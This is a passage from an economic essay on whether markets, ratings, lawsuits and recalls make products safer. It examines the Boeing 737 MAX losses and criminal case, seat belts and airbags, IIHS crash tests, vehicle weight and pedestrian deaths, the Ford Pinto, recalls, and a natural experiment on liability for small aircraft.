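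Training is also the only precaution included in the calculation. Boeing could have designed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once, as it did after the crashes. This would probably have cost much less than $200 million, although it might itself have raised questions about training. The calculation also leaves out most of the harm to the victims and their families. At $13 million per death, roughly the figure the Department of Transportation uses, the harm from 346 deaths comes to about $4.5 billion.

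Boeing's own loss was therefore about four times the value of the lives lost. The harm also included disruption to airlines and passengers, so s was less than 4, but still far higher than the 5–12% suggested by airlines' share prices after an average crash. If Boeing's managers had foreseen the disaster and its cost, financial self-interest would have been enough to make them prevent it.

### Why the threat of loss failed

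Ignorance explains much of why the prospect of heavy losses did not prevent the MAX's design flaws. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign but told the House committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he directly supervised. Teal had an obvious interest in saying this, but if it was true, he believed the risk was close to zero when he approved the design, and even the prospect of an $18 billion loss would not have deterred him.

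Boeing's priorities helped keep its managers ignorant. The company cut 2,000 hours of avionics testing in 2012 to save money. Employees who drew attention to MCAS risked adding to the training requirements that Boeing was trying to avoid. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, warned its general manager in the summer of 2018 that schedule pressure was damaging quality, and suggested halting production. According to Pierson, the manager replied that the military, where Pierson had seen such halts, was "not a profit-making organization".

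Boeing also rewarded employees years before the losses came. It gave Teal restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight in 2016, to thank him for keeping to the schedule. That September it gave its technical pilots an award for their work on training without a simulator. By the time of the first crash, Teal and the programme's general manager had moved to other jobs at Boeing, and the chief technical pilot had left for Southwest. Stock options give an employee some reason to avoid a later disaster, because they lose value when the share price falls, but this doesn't protect anyone from a danger the employee doesn't know about.

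The lack of competitors is a weaker explanation. An airline that gave up on the MAX could turn only to Airbus for a comparable large order, and would then have to retrain its pilots, so Boeing could expect to keep many customers even after a crash. But Boeing had rushed into the MAX because it feared losing customers to Airbus. Competition rewarded cheap training more reliably than it rewarded a second sensor, because airlines could compare fuel bills and training costs before they ordered but could not see how MCAS worked.

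FAA approval probably gave airlines false confidence, because they had little reason to suspect that the certificate rested on incomplete information. It may have reassured Boeing's senior managers too. A draft FAA review in February 2019 found that the MAX complied with the rules, which suggests that the rules were inadequate. But the false confidence doesn't show that Boeing would have been more careful without a regulator, since some of its employees knew exactly what they had kept from the FAA.

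The most convincing account is that Boeing's leaders did not know about the danger, though this is uncertain, and that employees below them were rewarded for meeting the schedule and keeping training costs low. The employees who knew about the danger could not change these priorities.

### The case that the market punished Boeing

Boeing lost $18 billion, equal to the profit on 1,200 to 1,500 MAXs. It reported its first annual loss in more than 20 years and had a new chief executive by January 2020. That month it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, which it had tried for eight years to avoid. Boeing's losses are evidence against the view that markets ignore safety.

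Boeing's shares rose 15%, from $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash to $440 in March 2019, nine days before the Ethiopian one. By then investors knew that the first crash had killed 189 people and that the aircraft had a system its pilots had not known about. In December 2019, with the MAX still grounded, the shares were at $355, down 19% from March. These prices are not adjusted for the wider market, so they are only a rough guide. But they fit what happened with the DC-10 in 1979, when the grounding appears to have cost the manufacturer more than passengers' fear did.

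Airlines sought compensation chiefly because they could not fly aircraft they had bought. Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each grounded MAX. The market penalty for Boeing was severe, but it came only after regulators had grounded the aircraft, which they did after the second crash.

### The door plug

Boeing's $18 billion loss did not prevent another safety failure. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that the bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. An FAA audit of MAX production then found 33 failures in 89 checks, as Cró and colleagues report. Unlike MCAS, the missing bolts were a manufacturing fault, so Boeing may have learned to design flight controls more carefully without fixing its factories.

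Investors reacted quickly this time. The event study by Cró and colleagues uses two windows for each of its eight events, one of three trading days and one of seven, both starting the day before the event.

| Company | Door plug, 3 days | Door plug, 7 days | Average of all eight events, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −5.95% | −10.95% | −6.30% |
| Airbus | +4.35% | +8.53% | +3.86% |
| Embraer | +1.56% | +2.29% | +3.64% |

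Airlines with more Boeing aircraft than the median lost 2.2% on average over seven days, while the rest gained 1.6%, though the gain was only weakly significant. That gives airlines some reason to press Boeing about quality, although changing a fleet takes years.

The average for Boeing probably overstates the effect of a typical incident. Three of the events happened on 7, 8 and 11 March, so their seven-day windows largely cover the same fall in the share price. Counting them as one event reduces the average loss from 6.3% to 5.2%. The study's significance tests account for such overlaps, but they do not separate the effects of the incidents. Some incidents also may not have been Boeing's fault, since airlines maintain their own aircraft. The door-plug result is the most informative, because the failure clearly came from the factory and no other incident in the sample was close to it in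 time.

### The criminal case

The door plug blew out two days before Boeing's agreement with federal prosecutors was due to expire. In 2021 the Justice Department had charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if it paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), by Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the victims' families, recounts how the families challenged this deal. Judge Reed O'Connor accepted that the 346 dead were victims of the crime and found that prosecutors should have consulted their families, but concluded that he could not offer them a remedy.

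In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms. In 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors dropped their demand for a guilty plea and asked him to dismiss the charge. They argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which was a real risk because a Texas jury had acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. O'Connor thought the deal failed to secure the accountability that passengers' safety required, but ruled that he had no power to block it and dismissed the case that November.

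On 31 March 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously refused to revive the prosecution, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Boeing's lawyer had told the court that more than 60 families supported the deal. Yamat reports that 31 families fought it, in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*.

The 2025 deal required Boeing to pay a $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million for the victims' families, and to spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The families' share is about $1.3 million per death. The fine is close to the $200 million that Boeing would have owed Southwest on the airline's firm orders if the FAA had required simulator training. In September 2025 the FAA separately proposed fining Boeing $3.1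 million, at most about a quarter of the profit on one MAX, for safety violations that included some connected with the door plug.

In 2026, more than seven years after the Ethiopian crash, civil cases had still not settled everything Boeing would have to pay. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes preparations for a third jury trial over damages from that crash, and Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge* reports more than a dozen lawsuits over the door plug. Shareholders accuse Boeing of hiding the MAX's safety problems, but an appeals court overturned a ruling that had let them sue as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

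## Cars: what buyers pay for and who else is hurt

Anyone buying a car in 1956 could see whether it had seat belts, unlike an airline ordering the 737 MAX, which had no view of how the flight controls worked. Car makers therefore had good reason to sell belts if buyers wanted them. But American makers came to believe that "safety doesn't sell". Many in the industry drew this conclusion from Ford's 1956 campaign, according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a note on an old advertisement by The Henry Ford, a museum.

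### Ford's 1956 campaign

Drivers had doubts about seat belts before the campaign. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history for the federal road safety agency, reports that the car maker Nash put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that owners had used only 1,000 of them. Many drivers thought they would be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car. But in accident records that Cornell University published in 1954, being thrown out more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Ford then compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 similar ones without them, and found about 60% less injury in the cars with belts.

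All of Ford's 1956 models had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way slowly in a crash. Seat belts and dashboard padding were optional. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it for promoting safety. But Chevrolet took the lead in sales, and in late January Ford's top managers ordered the public relations department to play safety down. By late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety.

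The sales figures do not show that the campaign failed. Ford's sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%, while that of General Motors (GM), which owned Chevrolet, stayed at 50.8%. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its own, so Ford might well have done worse. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected, or 12% of the year's total, but the figures do not confirm so large an effect.

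Buyers paid separately for the options, which makes their choices better evidence of demand. In the first year, 45% of Ford buyers ordered padding and, by Ford's count, one in seven ordered belts. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) gives a similar 14% for the safety package as a whole. Only 4% of buyers had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford ran short of belts because it suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers who had been making about 50 a month. Still, most Ford buyers went without belts, and only 5–7% of buyers across the industry ordered them.

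Ronan concludes that safety did sell, and repeats Ralph Nader's account that GM executives pressed Ford to end the campaign because talk of crashes would put people off driving. That account is second-hand, but GM's wider opposition to belts is well documented. GM refused to help pay for the Cornell research, and an industry association that it dominated opposed a common standard for belts. In early 1956 the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands of belt and found that two-thirds failed, including belts offered by GM's Chevrolet and Pontiac divisions. Buyers could see that a car had a belt but not whether it would hold, so even those who wanted protection had reason to doubt its value.

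Insurers had little success in changing buyers' minds. At least one company took 10% off the premium of drivers who fitted two or more seat belts. An insurer can check that a car has seat belts, but not that the driver regularly wears one.

Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and led to 200,000 deaths. The figure is based on the assumption that everybody would otherwise have had belts and worn them, which is hard to believe when so few buyers ordered them. The true number of deaths was probably far smaller.

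### Belts and airbags after 1956

In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin had designed to hold both the hips and the chest. Volvo let other car makers use the patent for free, which allowed them to copy the better belt but did not give them a reason to. By doing so, it gave up the kind of advantage that Thomson-Houston had hoped to gain from its patents on electrical safety devices. Volvo probably got some of the value back through its reputation for safe cars, though nobody can say how much.

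Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, after hearings and a best-selling book by Ralph Nader. The first federal standards took effect in 1968 and required seat belts, padded interiors, stronger door latches and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Ford had offered versions of most of these features in 1956. The Act deserves only part of the credit for seat belts, because several states had already required them and most makers were fitting them in front seats by the mid-1960s.

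In the early 1980s, fewer than one in five American drivers wore the seat belts in their cars. In 1984 New York became the first state to require drivers to wear them, and about nine in ten American drivers now do. People not wearing belts still account for about half of the front-seat occupants who die in crashes, according to IIHS (2025), an overview of car safety tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

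GM tried to sell airbags before any rule required them. It put them in a test fleet of 1,000 Chevrolets and then offered them to the public in Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs from 1974 to 1976. Smith (1977), in *Air Bag Update*, counted about 11,000 GM cars with airbags on the road. Subtracting the test fleet leaves only about 10,000 for private buyers over three model years.

Buyers had little proof that airbags worked. The 11,000 cars had covered more than 400 million miles, which Smith considered too little for statistically valid conclusions. The American death rate was then a little over three per 100 million miles, so ordinary cars would have had about 13 deaths over that distance. Even if airbags had prevented a quarter of those deaths, the drop from 13 to 10 could easily have been chance. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint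 System Marketing* (1983), which draws on interviews with dealers and consumers, found that sellers would first have to ease the fears and doubts that let people dismiss airbags as poor value.

GM later promised the transportation secretary that it would install airbags in its large 1982 cars, but then decided not to. Nader's *Is GM Full of Hot Air?* criticized the reversal. American makers did not have to fit airbags in every new car until the late 1990s.

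The Bricklin Safety Vehicle-1, a 1970s sports car advertised as safe, was another test of the slogan. *'Safety Doesn't Sell'*, a conference paper on the car's marketing, has a question mark after the word "failed" in its subtitle. The manufacturer did go out of business, but new car companies usually do, so its failure is weak evidence that safety doesn't sell.

Judging by the record, some buyers would pay for safety, but too few to get safety devices into every car, particularly when a device was new and its benefit was hard to see.

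### What crash tests changed

Buyers can't tell by looking at a car how its frame will fold in a collision. The federal government began crash-testing cars for the public in the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, began its own tests in 1995. IIHS crashes a car with dummies inside, rates the model good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and publishes the result. Since 2005 it has also given awards to models that do well. The ratings help buyers judge safety they can't see, as Underwriters Laboratories' mark did for electrical fittings, but they also distinguish between products that are all legal to sell.

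Carmakers have responded to one crash test after another. In the first IIHS test, 40% of the car's width strikes a barrier. Most models did badly at first, but every model now earns a good rating, according to IIHS's *About our tests*. The driver of a good-rated model is 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than the driver of a poor-rated one. Other models of the same period also had better belts and airbags, so the test doesn't account for all of the improvement in car safety since 1995.

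By 2012 the original test no longer separated good cars from bad ones, but people were still dying in crashes that struck only a front corner of the car. These made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars with good ratings. IIHS therefore added the small-overlap test. A car traveling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only 25% of its width, so the impact often misses the beams that normally absorb the energy. Engineers then measure how far the wreckage has pushed into the cabin and how badly the crash would have injured a driver.

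In the first ratings from IIHS's small overlap front crash test, only about 10% of models were rated good and 40% were rated poor. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had strengthened the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that almost all models were rated good by 2023.

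These redesigns also helped in real crashes. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* compared the rates at which drivers died in police-reported frontal crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of good-rated models were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable models and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% could be due to chance. Crash records do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the study included every frontal crash. If small-overlap crashes cause a quarter of the deaths and the whole benefit comes from those crashes, drivers of good-rated models are almost 50% less likely to die in them than drivers of poor-rated models.

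The redesigns suggest that makers expected a poor rating to reduce sales. We can't tell from them how many buyers chose a different car because of a rating, and a maker may fix a fault for fear of bad publicity even if few buyers would have noticed.

### The untested side

IIHS first ran the small-overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver. In 2016 it tried the passenger's side on seven small SUVs that had all rated good for drivers. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have rated good for passengers. Three would have rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side.

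Toyota said it had strengthened the driver's side first instead of waiting until it could redesign both, according to *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test*. This is a fair defence, because a design that saves drivers now is better than a symmetrical one years later, and IIHS had itself encouraged carmakers to do this in the short term if it meant protecting more drivers sooner. But some models that looked symmetrical also did worse on the passenger's side, so a buyer could not have found the difference by inspecting the car.

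IIHS also ran the older 40% test on the RAV4's passenger side, and the car earned a good rating. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the side where American passengers sit, so a maker selling worldwide had to strengthen both sides for it. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and its ratings didn't cover the passenger's side, where the RAV4 did badly. IIHS ran this comparison on only two models, but it is hard to explain the RAV4's results except by which crashes were normally tested on the passenger's side.

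IIHS announced a passenger-side rating in 2017. None of the first midsize cars it tested had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). These cars are not strictly comparable with the SUVs, because they were different models and makers had had a year's warning. By 2023, nearly every model IIHS tested rated good on both sides.

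IIHS has found similar gaps elsewhere. Makers often sold their best headlights only as expensive options until IIHS began rating headlights in 2016. In 2022 it added a dummy to the back seat in its crash test to encourage the kind of safety improvements makers had already made in the front. Makers did work on some untested features, but a rating got them to act sooner. IIHS can respond to gaps because it keeps studying fatal crashes and changing its tests, and buyers would gradually have stopped learning anything from a test that stayed the same.

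### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety rules had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that drivers take more risks when their cars protect them better, because they have less to lose by driving fast. Economists call the same effect moral hazard when insurance leads people to take more risks. Peltzman projected how many people would have died after 1966 if earlier patterns had continued, and found that the actual number was no lower. He also found some signs that more of the dead were pedestrians. His conclusion depends heavily on the projection, which he could not check.

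According to IIHS, a lap and shoulder belt reduces the risk of death by 45% for people in the front seats of a car. A belted driver would have to crash about 1.8 times as often (1 divided by 0.55) to cancel that benefit. If he crashed 10% more often, his own risk would still be about 40% lower than without a belt, but the risk to pedestrians, whom the belt doesn't protect, would rise by 10%.

Later evidence counts against a large effect. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat-belt use across the American states and reported in 2003 that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Studies of automatic emergency braking also count against a large effect, because cars with it have half as many police-reported collisions with the vehicle in front as cars without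 it. That figure already includes any such collisions that happened because drivers relied on the brakes and paid less attention, but it leaves out any extra crashes of other kinds.

Heavier vehicles may be better evidence for Peltzman's argument that people drive less carefully when they feel safer. One study of three states found that, among drivers of the same age, 4,000-pound vehicles had 39% more accidents than 2,000-pound ones. However, careless people may prefer big vehicles, and a heavy vehicle takes longer to stop whoever drives it.

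### Weight and the other driver

A buyer can also make himself safer while putting other people in more danger, without driving any differently. Anderson and Auffhammer (2011), in *Pounds That Kill*, measured this using police reports of two-vehicle collisions in eight states. They used vehicle identification numbers to find what each vehicle weighed, and had complete weights for 4.8 million vehicles. Their preferred calculation accounts for the weight of both vehicles, whether each was a light truck (a pickup, SUV or minivan), the age and sex of the drivers, belt use, the weather, the time and the city.

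Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 0.11 percentage points, or 47%. If the striking vehicle was a light truck, the chance rose by a further 0.09 percentage points at the same weight. Stiff frames and high fronts could explain this, but Anderson and Auffhammer could not rule out that more aggressive drivers buy light trucks.

They checked in several ways whether the effect of weight was due to the drivers. In collisions between two vehicles of equal weight, heavier pairs had no more deaths than lighter ones, which suggests that people in heavy vehicles do not have unusually violent crashes. The effect of weight also held when they allowed for make and model, and when they used only the differences in weight that came from the number of people on board.

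An extra 1,000 pounds also cut the risk to a vehicle's own occupants by about 0.10 points. The table combines the two effects for an average collision.

| Chance of a death in your vehicle | The other driver keeps a lighter vehicle | The other driver adds 1,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| You keep a lighter vehicle | 0.23% | 0.34% |
| You add 1,000 pounds | 0.13% | 0.24% |

You are safer in a heavier vehicle, whatever the other driver does. If you both buy one, you are each about as safe as before and have paid for more steel and fuel. This is a collective action problem among buyers, and better information about safety would make it worse. Anderson and Auffhammer compare it to an arms race. The average new light vehicle in America weighed 4,060 pounds in 1975. The average was down to 3,228 in 1980, when fuel was expensive and new efficiency rules were in force, but it was back at the 1975 level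 by 2005.

Lawsuits make buyers of heavy vehicles pay for little of the danger to others. A driver is liable only if he was negligent, and driving a heavy vehicle is not negligent. Even a driver at fault rarely pays much. The federal Department of Transportation then valued a life at $5.8 million, while 44 states required $25,000 or less of insurance for each person injured. A driver with $25,000 of insurance and no other assets could pay only about 0.4% of the value of a life. A driver who paid $1 million would cover about 17%, but only 7% of American families had more than $1 million in 2001.

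If a life is valued at $5.8 million, each extra 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight adds about $6,400 of expected harm to the people in the other vehicle in each reported collision. In the published version of the study, Anderson and Auffhammer put the total cost to others at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a petrol tax of 97 cents a gallon. They considered such a tax, or a mileage tax that rises with vehicle weight, as a way to make drivers bear the cost.

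Car makers have little reason to make their vehicles less dangerous to people in other cars. A maker that sold lighter vehicles would mostly protect other companies' customers and leave its own less safe. Crash ratings do not help much, because they mainly measure how well a vehicle protects the people inside it. When SUVs became a growing danger to people in ordinary cars, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) designed a side-impact test that struck cars with a barrier the size of an SUV or pickup. The test led to stronger doorposts and side airbags, which saved lives, but it gave nobody a reason to make SUVs less dangerous.

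### Pedestrians

Pedestrians do not buy the vehicles that hit them. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects from state records that drivers killed 6,732 pedestrians in the United States in 2025. That is 7% fewer than in 2024 and the third annual fall in a row, but 5% more than in 2019. Federal data for 2024, which use a narrower definition, show 7,080 deaths. Pedestrians made up 18% of all road deaths that year, up from 15.5% in 2015.

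Among pedestrian deaths in which the type of vehicle is known, light trucks struck 50.4% of the victims and passenger cars 40.6%. Light trucks are a concern partly because their high fronts hit adults in the chest or head instead of the legs. Tyndall (2024), in *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*, matched crash records to vehicle dimensions and found that a 10-centimetre increase in front height was associated with a 22% greater risk of death for a pedestrian who was hit. He estimated that limiting front height to 1.25 metres would save 509 lives a year.

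The shape of a vehicle's front matters as well as its height. Hu, Monfort and Cicchino (2024), in *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity*, studied 17,897 crashes in seven states and measured the fronts of 2,958 kinds of vehicle from photographs. Vehicles with tall, blunt fronts were about 44% more likely to kill a pedestrian than those with low, sloping ones. Among vehicles with bonnets 30 to 40 inches high, a blunt front raised the risk by 26%, while those with sloping fronts were about as safe as low cars, according to IIHS's *Vehicles with higher, more vertical front ends pose greater risk to pedestrians*. A sloping front did not reduce the risk on the tallest vehicles.

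Vehicle design explains only part of the death toll. The 509 lives in Tyndall's estimate equal about 7% of pedestrian deaths in 2024. More than three-quarters of the pedestrian deaths that year happened after dark, and 62% happened where records show no sidewalk. Speed also matters. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* estimates that reducing the impact speed from 30 to 25 miles per hour cuts a pedestrian's risk of serious injury from 50% to 32%.

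Still, making bonnets lower or more sloping would sacrifice unusually little. A heavy frame at least protects the people who pay for it, but Hu sees "no functional benefit" in massive, blocky fronts. Some buyers evidently like how these fronts look, so a maker that gave them up would risk losing customers to protect people who are not its customers. Victims often cannot make the driver pay, let alone the maker; in 2024, the driver fled in almost a quarter of pedestrian deaths.

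European rules have required new cars to pass pedestrian impact tests since 2005. In September 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety agency, proposed its first standard for how well a vehicle's front must protect a pedestrian's head. The agency estimated that the standard would save 67 lives a year, but had not made it final by the end of 2024. A separate rule it issued in 2024 requires automatic braking, including for pedestrians, on new cars and light trucks from September 2029.

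Automatic braking that detects pedestrians reduces crashes with them by about a quarter, according to IIHS. It began rating these systems in 2019, and in 2022 it added a night-time test after finding that most worked poorly in the dark, when most pedestrian deaths occur. The rating covers only whether the vehicle brakes in time, so a pickup with a tall, blunt front can still earn the top mark.

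## Lawsuits and recalls

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products, and a firm that expects to pay has a reason to change a design before it hurts anyone. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) estimates that Americans filed about 79,000 such suits in 2006. A driver hurt by a fault in her own car has a better chance of collecting from the manufacturer than a pedestrian hit by a tall pickup, who has little hope of collecting from the company that designed it.

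### From expected damages to a safer design

Suppose a loose wire in a toaster can start a fire that does $100,000 of harm. Without inspection, this happens in three toasters in 100,000, so the expected harm is $3 a toaster. An inspection that costs $1 a toaster would cut the risk to one in 100,000 and the expected harm to $1. A maker that expects every victim to sue and win saves $2 in damages by spending $1, so it starts inspecting before the first fire. If it expects to pay only one victim in four, the inspection saves 50 cents in damages, which is less than it costs, so the maker doesn't inspect.

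Suppose the maker does inspect, but misses one toaster with a loose wire, and it burns down a kitchen. Under a negligence rule, the owner probably loses her case because the inspection was reasonable. Under strict liability, she only has to show that the toaster was defective, so the careful maker still pays about $1 a toaster in damages.

Either rule gives the maker a reason to inspect. But suppose its engineers know of a better joint that costs 40 cents and would halve the remaining risk. Under strict liability, the joint saves the maker 50 cents in damages, so it pays for itself. Under negligence, the maker gains nothing from the joint unless a court would have known to require it. Strict liability therefore works better when the firm knows more than the court does.

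The word "strict" in strict product liability is a little misleading. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) explains that the product must still be defective, so someone who starts a fire by leaving a tea towel on a sound toaster gets no compensation. A product can be defective because the maker built that unit badly, designed the whole line badly or failed to warn of a danger. In design cases, courts mostly ask whether a safer alternative was available at a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care.

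### The Ford Pinto

In the popular account of the Ford Pinto, Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than spending $11 a car to protect the fuel tank, so it left the tank as it was.

The Pinto went on sale in 1970 with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could push it against the axle and tear it open. In 1972 a stalled Pinto caught fire when another car hit it on a California motorway. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

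The $11 comes from a real Ford document, but Gary Schwartz, a law professor, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that most people have misunderstood it. Ford wrote it in 1973, after the Pinto was on the road, to argue against a safety standard that the federal road safety agency was considering. The document dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers and covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks of all American makes. The trial judge kept it out of evidence, so Grimshaw's jury never saw it.

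The document set a cost of $137 million against benefits of $49.5 million, mostly from preventing 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each. The federal agency had set that value, based largely on lost earnings. The Department of Transportation now uses a figure of more than $13 million, or a little under $2 million in the money of the time. At that value, the benefits would have been more than $300 million, over twice the cost. The notorious calculation counted the whole loss to society, as it should have, rather than what Ford would pay in court, but it used a very low value for a life.

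The trial record is damaging to Ford even without it. According to the appeal court's 1981 opinion, Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable at about 20 miles per hour, and changes costing $15.30 a car would have made it safe at 34 to 38. The court also cited a 1971 report recommending that Ford delay better tank protection from 1974 until 1976, which would save $20.9 million. Schwartz accepted that Ford had traded safety for cost, but he rejected the claim that the Pinto was a firetrap. The federal agency counted 27 deaths in Pinto fires after rear collisions, while the magazine *Mother Jones* had claimed at least 500. The Pinto did worse than average in such fires, but its overall death rate was ordinary for a small car.

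The threat of lawsuits could hardly have influenced the Pinto's original design much. Strict liability was only a few years old when Ford's engineers were working on it, and federal appeal courts still disagreed on whether a car maker had any duty to protect people in a collision. The law under which Ford was punished in 1978 was much harsher than the law those engineers would have had in mind a decade earlier.

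John Graham, whose work Polinsky and Shavell summarise, concluded that Ford later improved the tank mainly because of publicity and pressure from regulators. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978. Graham also studied four other vehicle safety problems and never found that liability was necessary for the improvement, although in some cases it may have been sufficient or made the improvement happen sooner.

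Indiana also prosecuted Ford over a fatal Pinto crash. According to Epstein, a law professor, feelings were so strong by then that Ford had the trial moved about fifty miles to the small town of Winamac. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980.

The case may, unfortunately, have taught manufacturers that it is legally risky to weigh the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors punished a car maker more heavily if it had made this comparison. A company that expects such punishment has a reason to avoid putting the comparison on paper, and perhaps to avoid making it at all.

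### What recalls cost shareholders

A recall can cost a firm more than the repairs if customers lose confidence in the firm. In 1985 the economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman used event studies to measure shareholders' losses from drug and car recalls. They found that these losses far exceeded the direct cost of repairing or destroying the faulty products. Shares in competitors that had recalled nothing also fell.

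In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly reanalyzed the car recalls. After correcting problems in the data, they found little evidence that a recall hurt the shareholders of the carmaker or its competitors. They did not dispute the results for drugs. The difference between drugs and cars is plausible, because a patient can easily switch to another medicine, while a car owner usually gets a free repair and keeps the car. Carmakers also announce so many recalls that investors may expect a certain number every year.

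Some dangers do drive customers away. Polinsky and Shavell report that worldwide sales of Firestone tyres dropped by half after a recall, and that the juice maker Odwalla lost 90% of its sales when contaminated juice killed one person and made sixty others ill. Polinsky and Shavell chose these famous cases to show how strong the effect can be, so the cases are weak evidence about ordinary recalls.

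Customers also punished firms that had probably made no mistake. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after a criminal poisoned some capsules, killing seven people. It recovered to 24% with new packaging and free coupons. Audi's American sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 23,000 in 1988 because of reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, but a federal study later attributed the acceleration to driver error.

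Once a dangerous product is on sale, however, the firm has a reason to delay a recall, because it could lose customers. Goldberg and Zipursky point out that Firestone's tyres had probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall.

### A natural experiment with small aircraft

A 1994 change in American law let two economists study how liability affects the people who use a product. Makers of small private aircraft had increased their annual spending on claims and legal defence from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Because aircraft last for decades, a company could be sued over one it had built in the 1930s. Cessna and Beech stopped making small aircraft, and Piper went bankrupt. Congress then passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended makers' liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old.

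If makers are no longer liable for accidents, they may take less care while owners take more, and the accident rate normally shows only the combined result. But in 1994 makers could not change the design of aircraft they had sold 18 years earlier, so any change in the older aircraft's accident rate had to come mainly from their owners and pilots.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, took a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the federal register and followed them from 1982 to 2003. In simplified form, they measured

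(change in accidents among aircraft over 18) − (change in accidents among younger aircraft).

The estimates also allowed for each aircraft's age, model, year of manufacture and use. The average chance of an accident was about 0.74% a year. After owners of older aircraft lost the right to sue, the chance for those aircraft fell by about 0.08 percentage points, or 11%, relative to younger aircraft.

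A second test looked only at the years after the law, as one aircraft after another turned 18, and found a fall of almost 12%. A check that used a false date for the law, 1987, found no effect, as it should if the method is sound. A narrower comparison of aircraft aged 17 and 19 suggested a fall of 15%, but chance could explain it. The final estimate in the journal version, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), is 13.6%, according to Tabarrok in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

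Owners seem to have become more careful. They retired more of their old aircraft and flew less at night. Accident records overrepresent careless pilots, so to study other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, which should affect careful and careless pilots more evenly. In this group, pilots of aircraft without liability cover were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and annual inspections rose by 14.5%.

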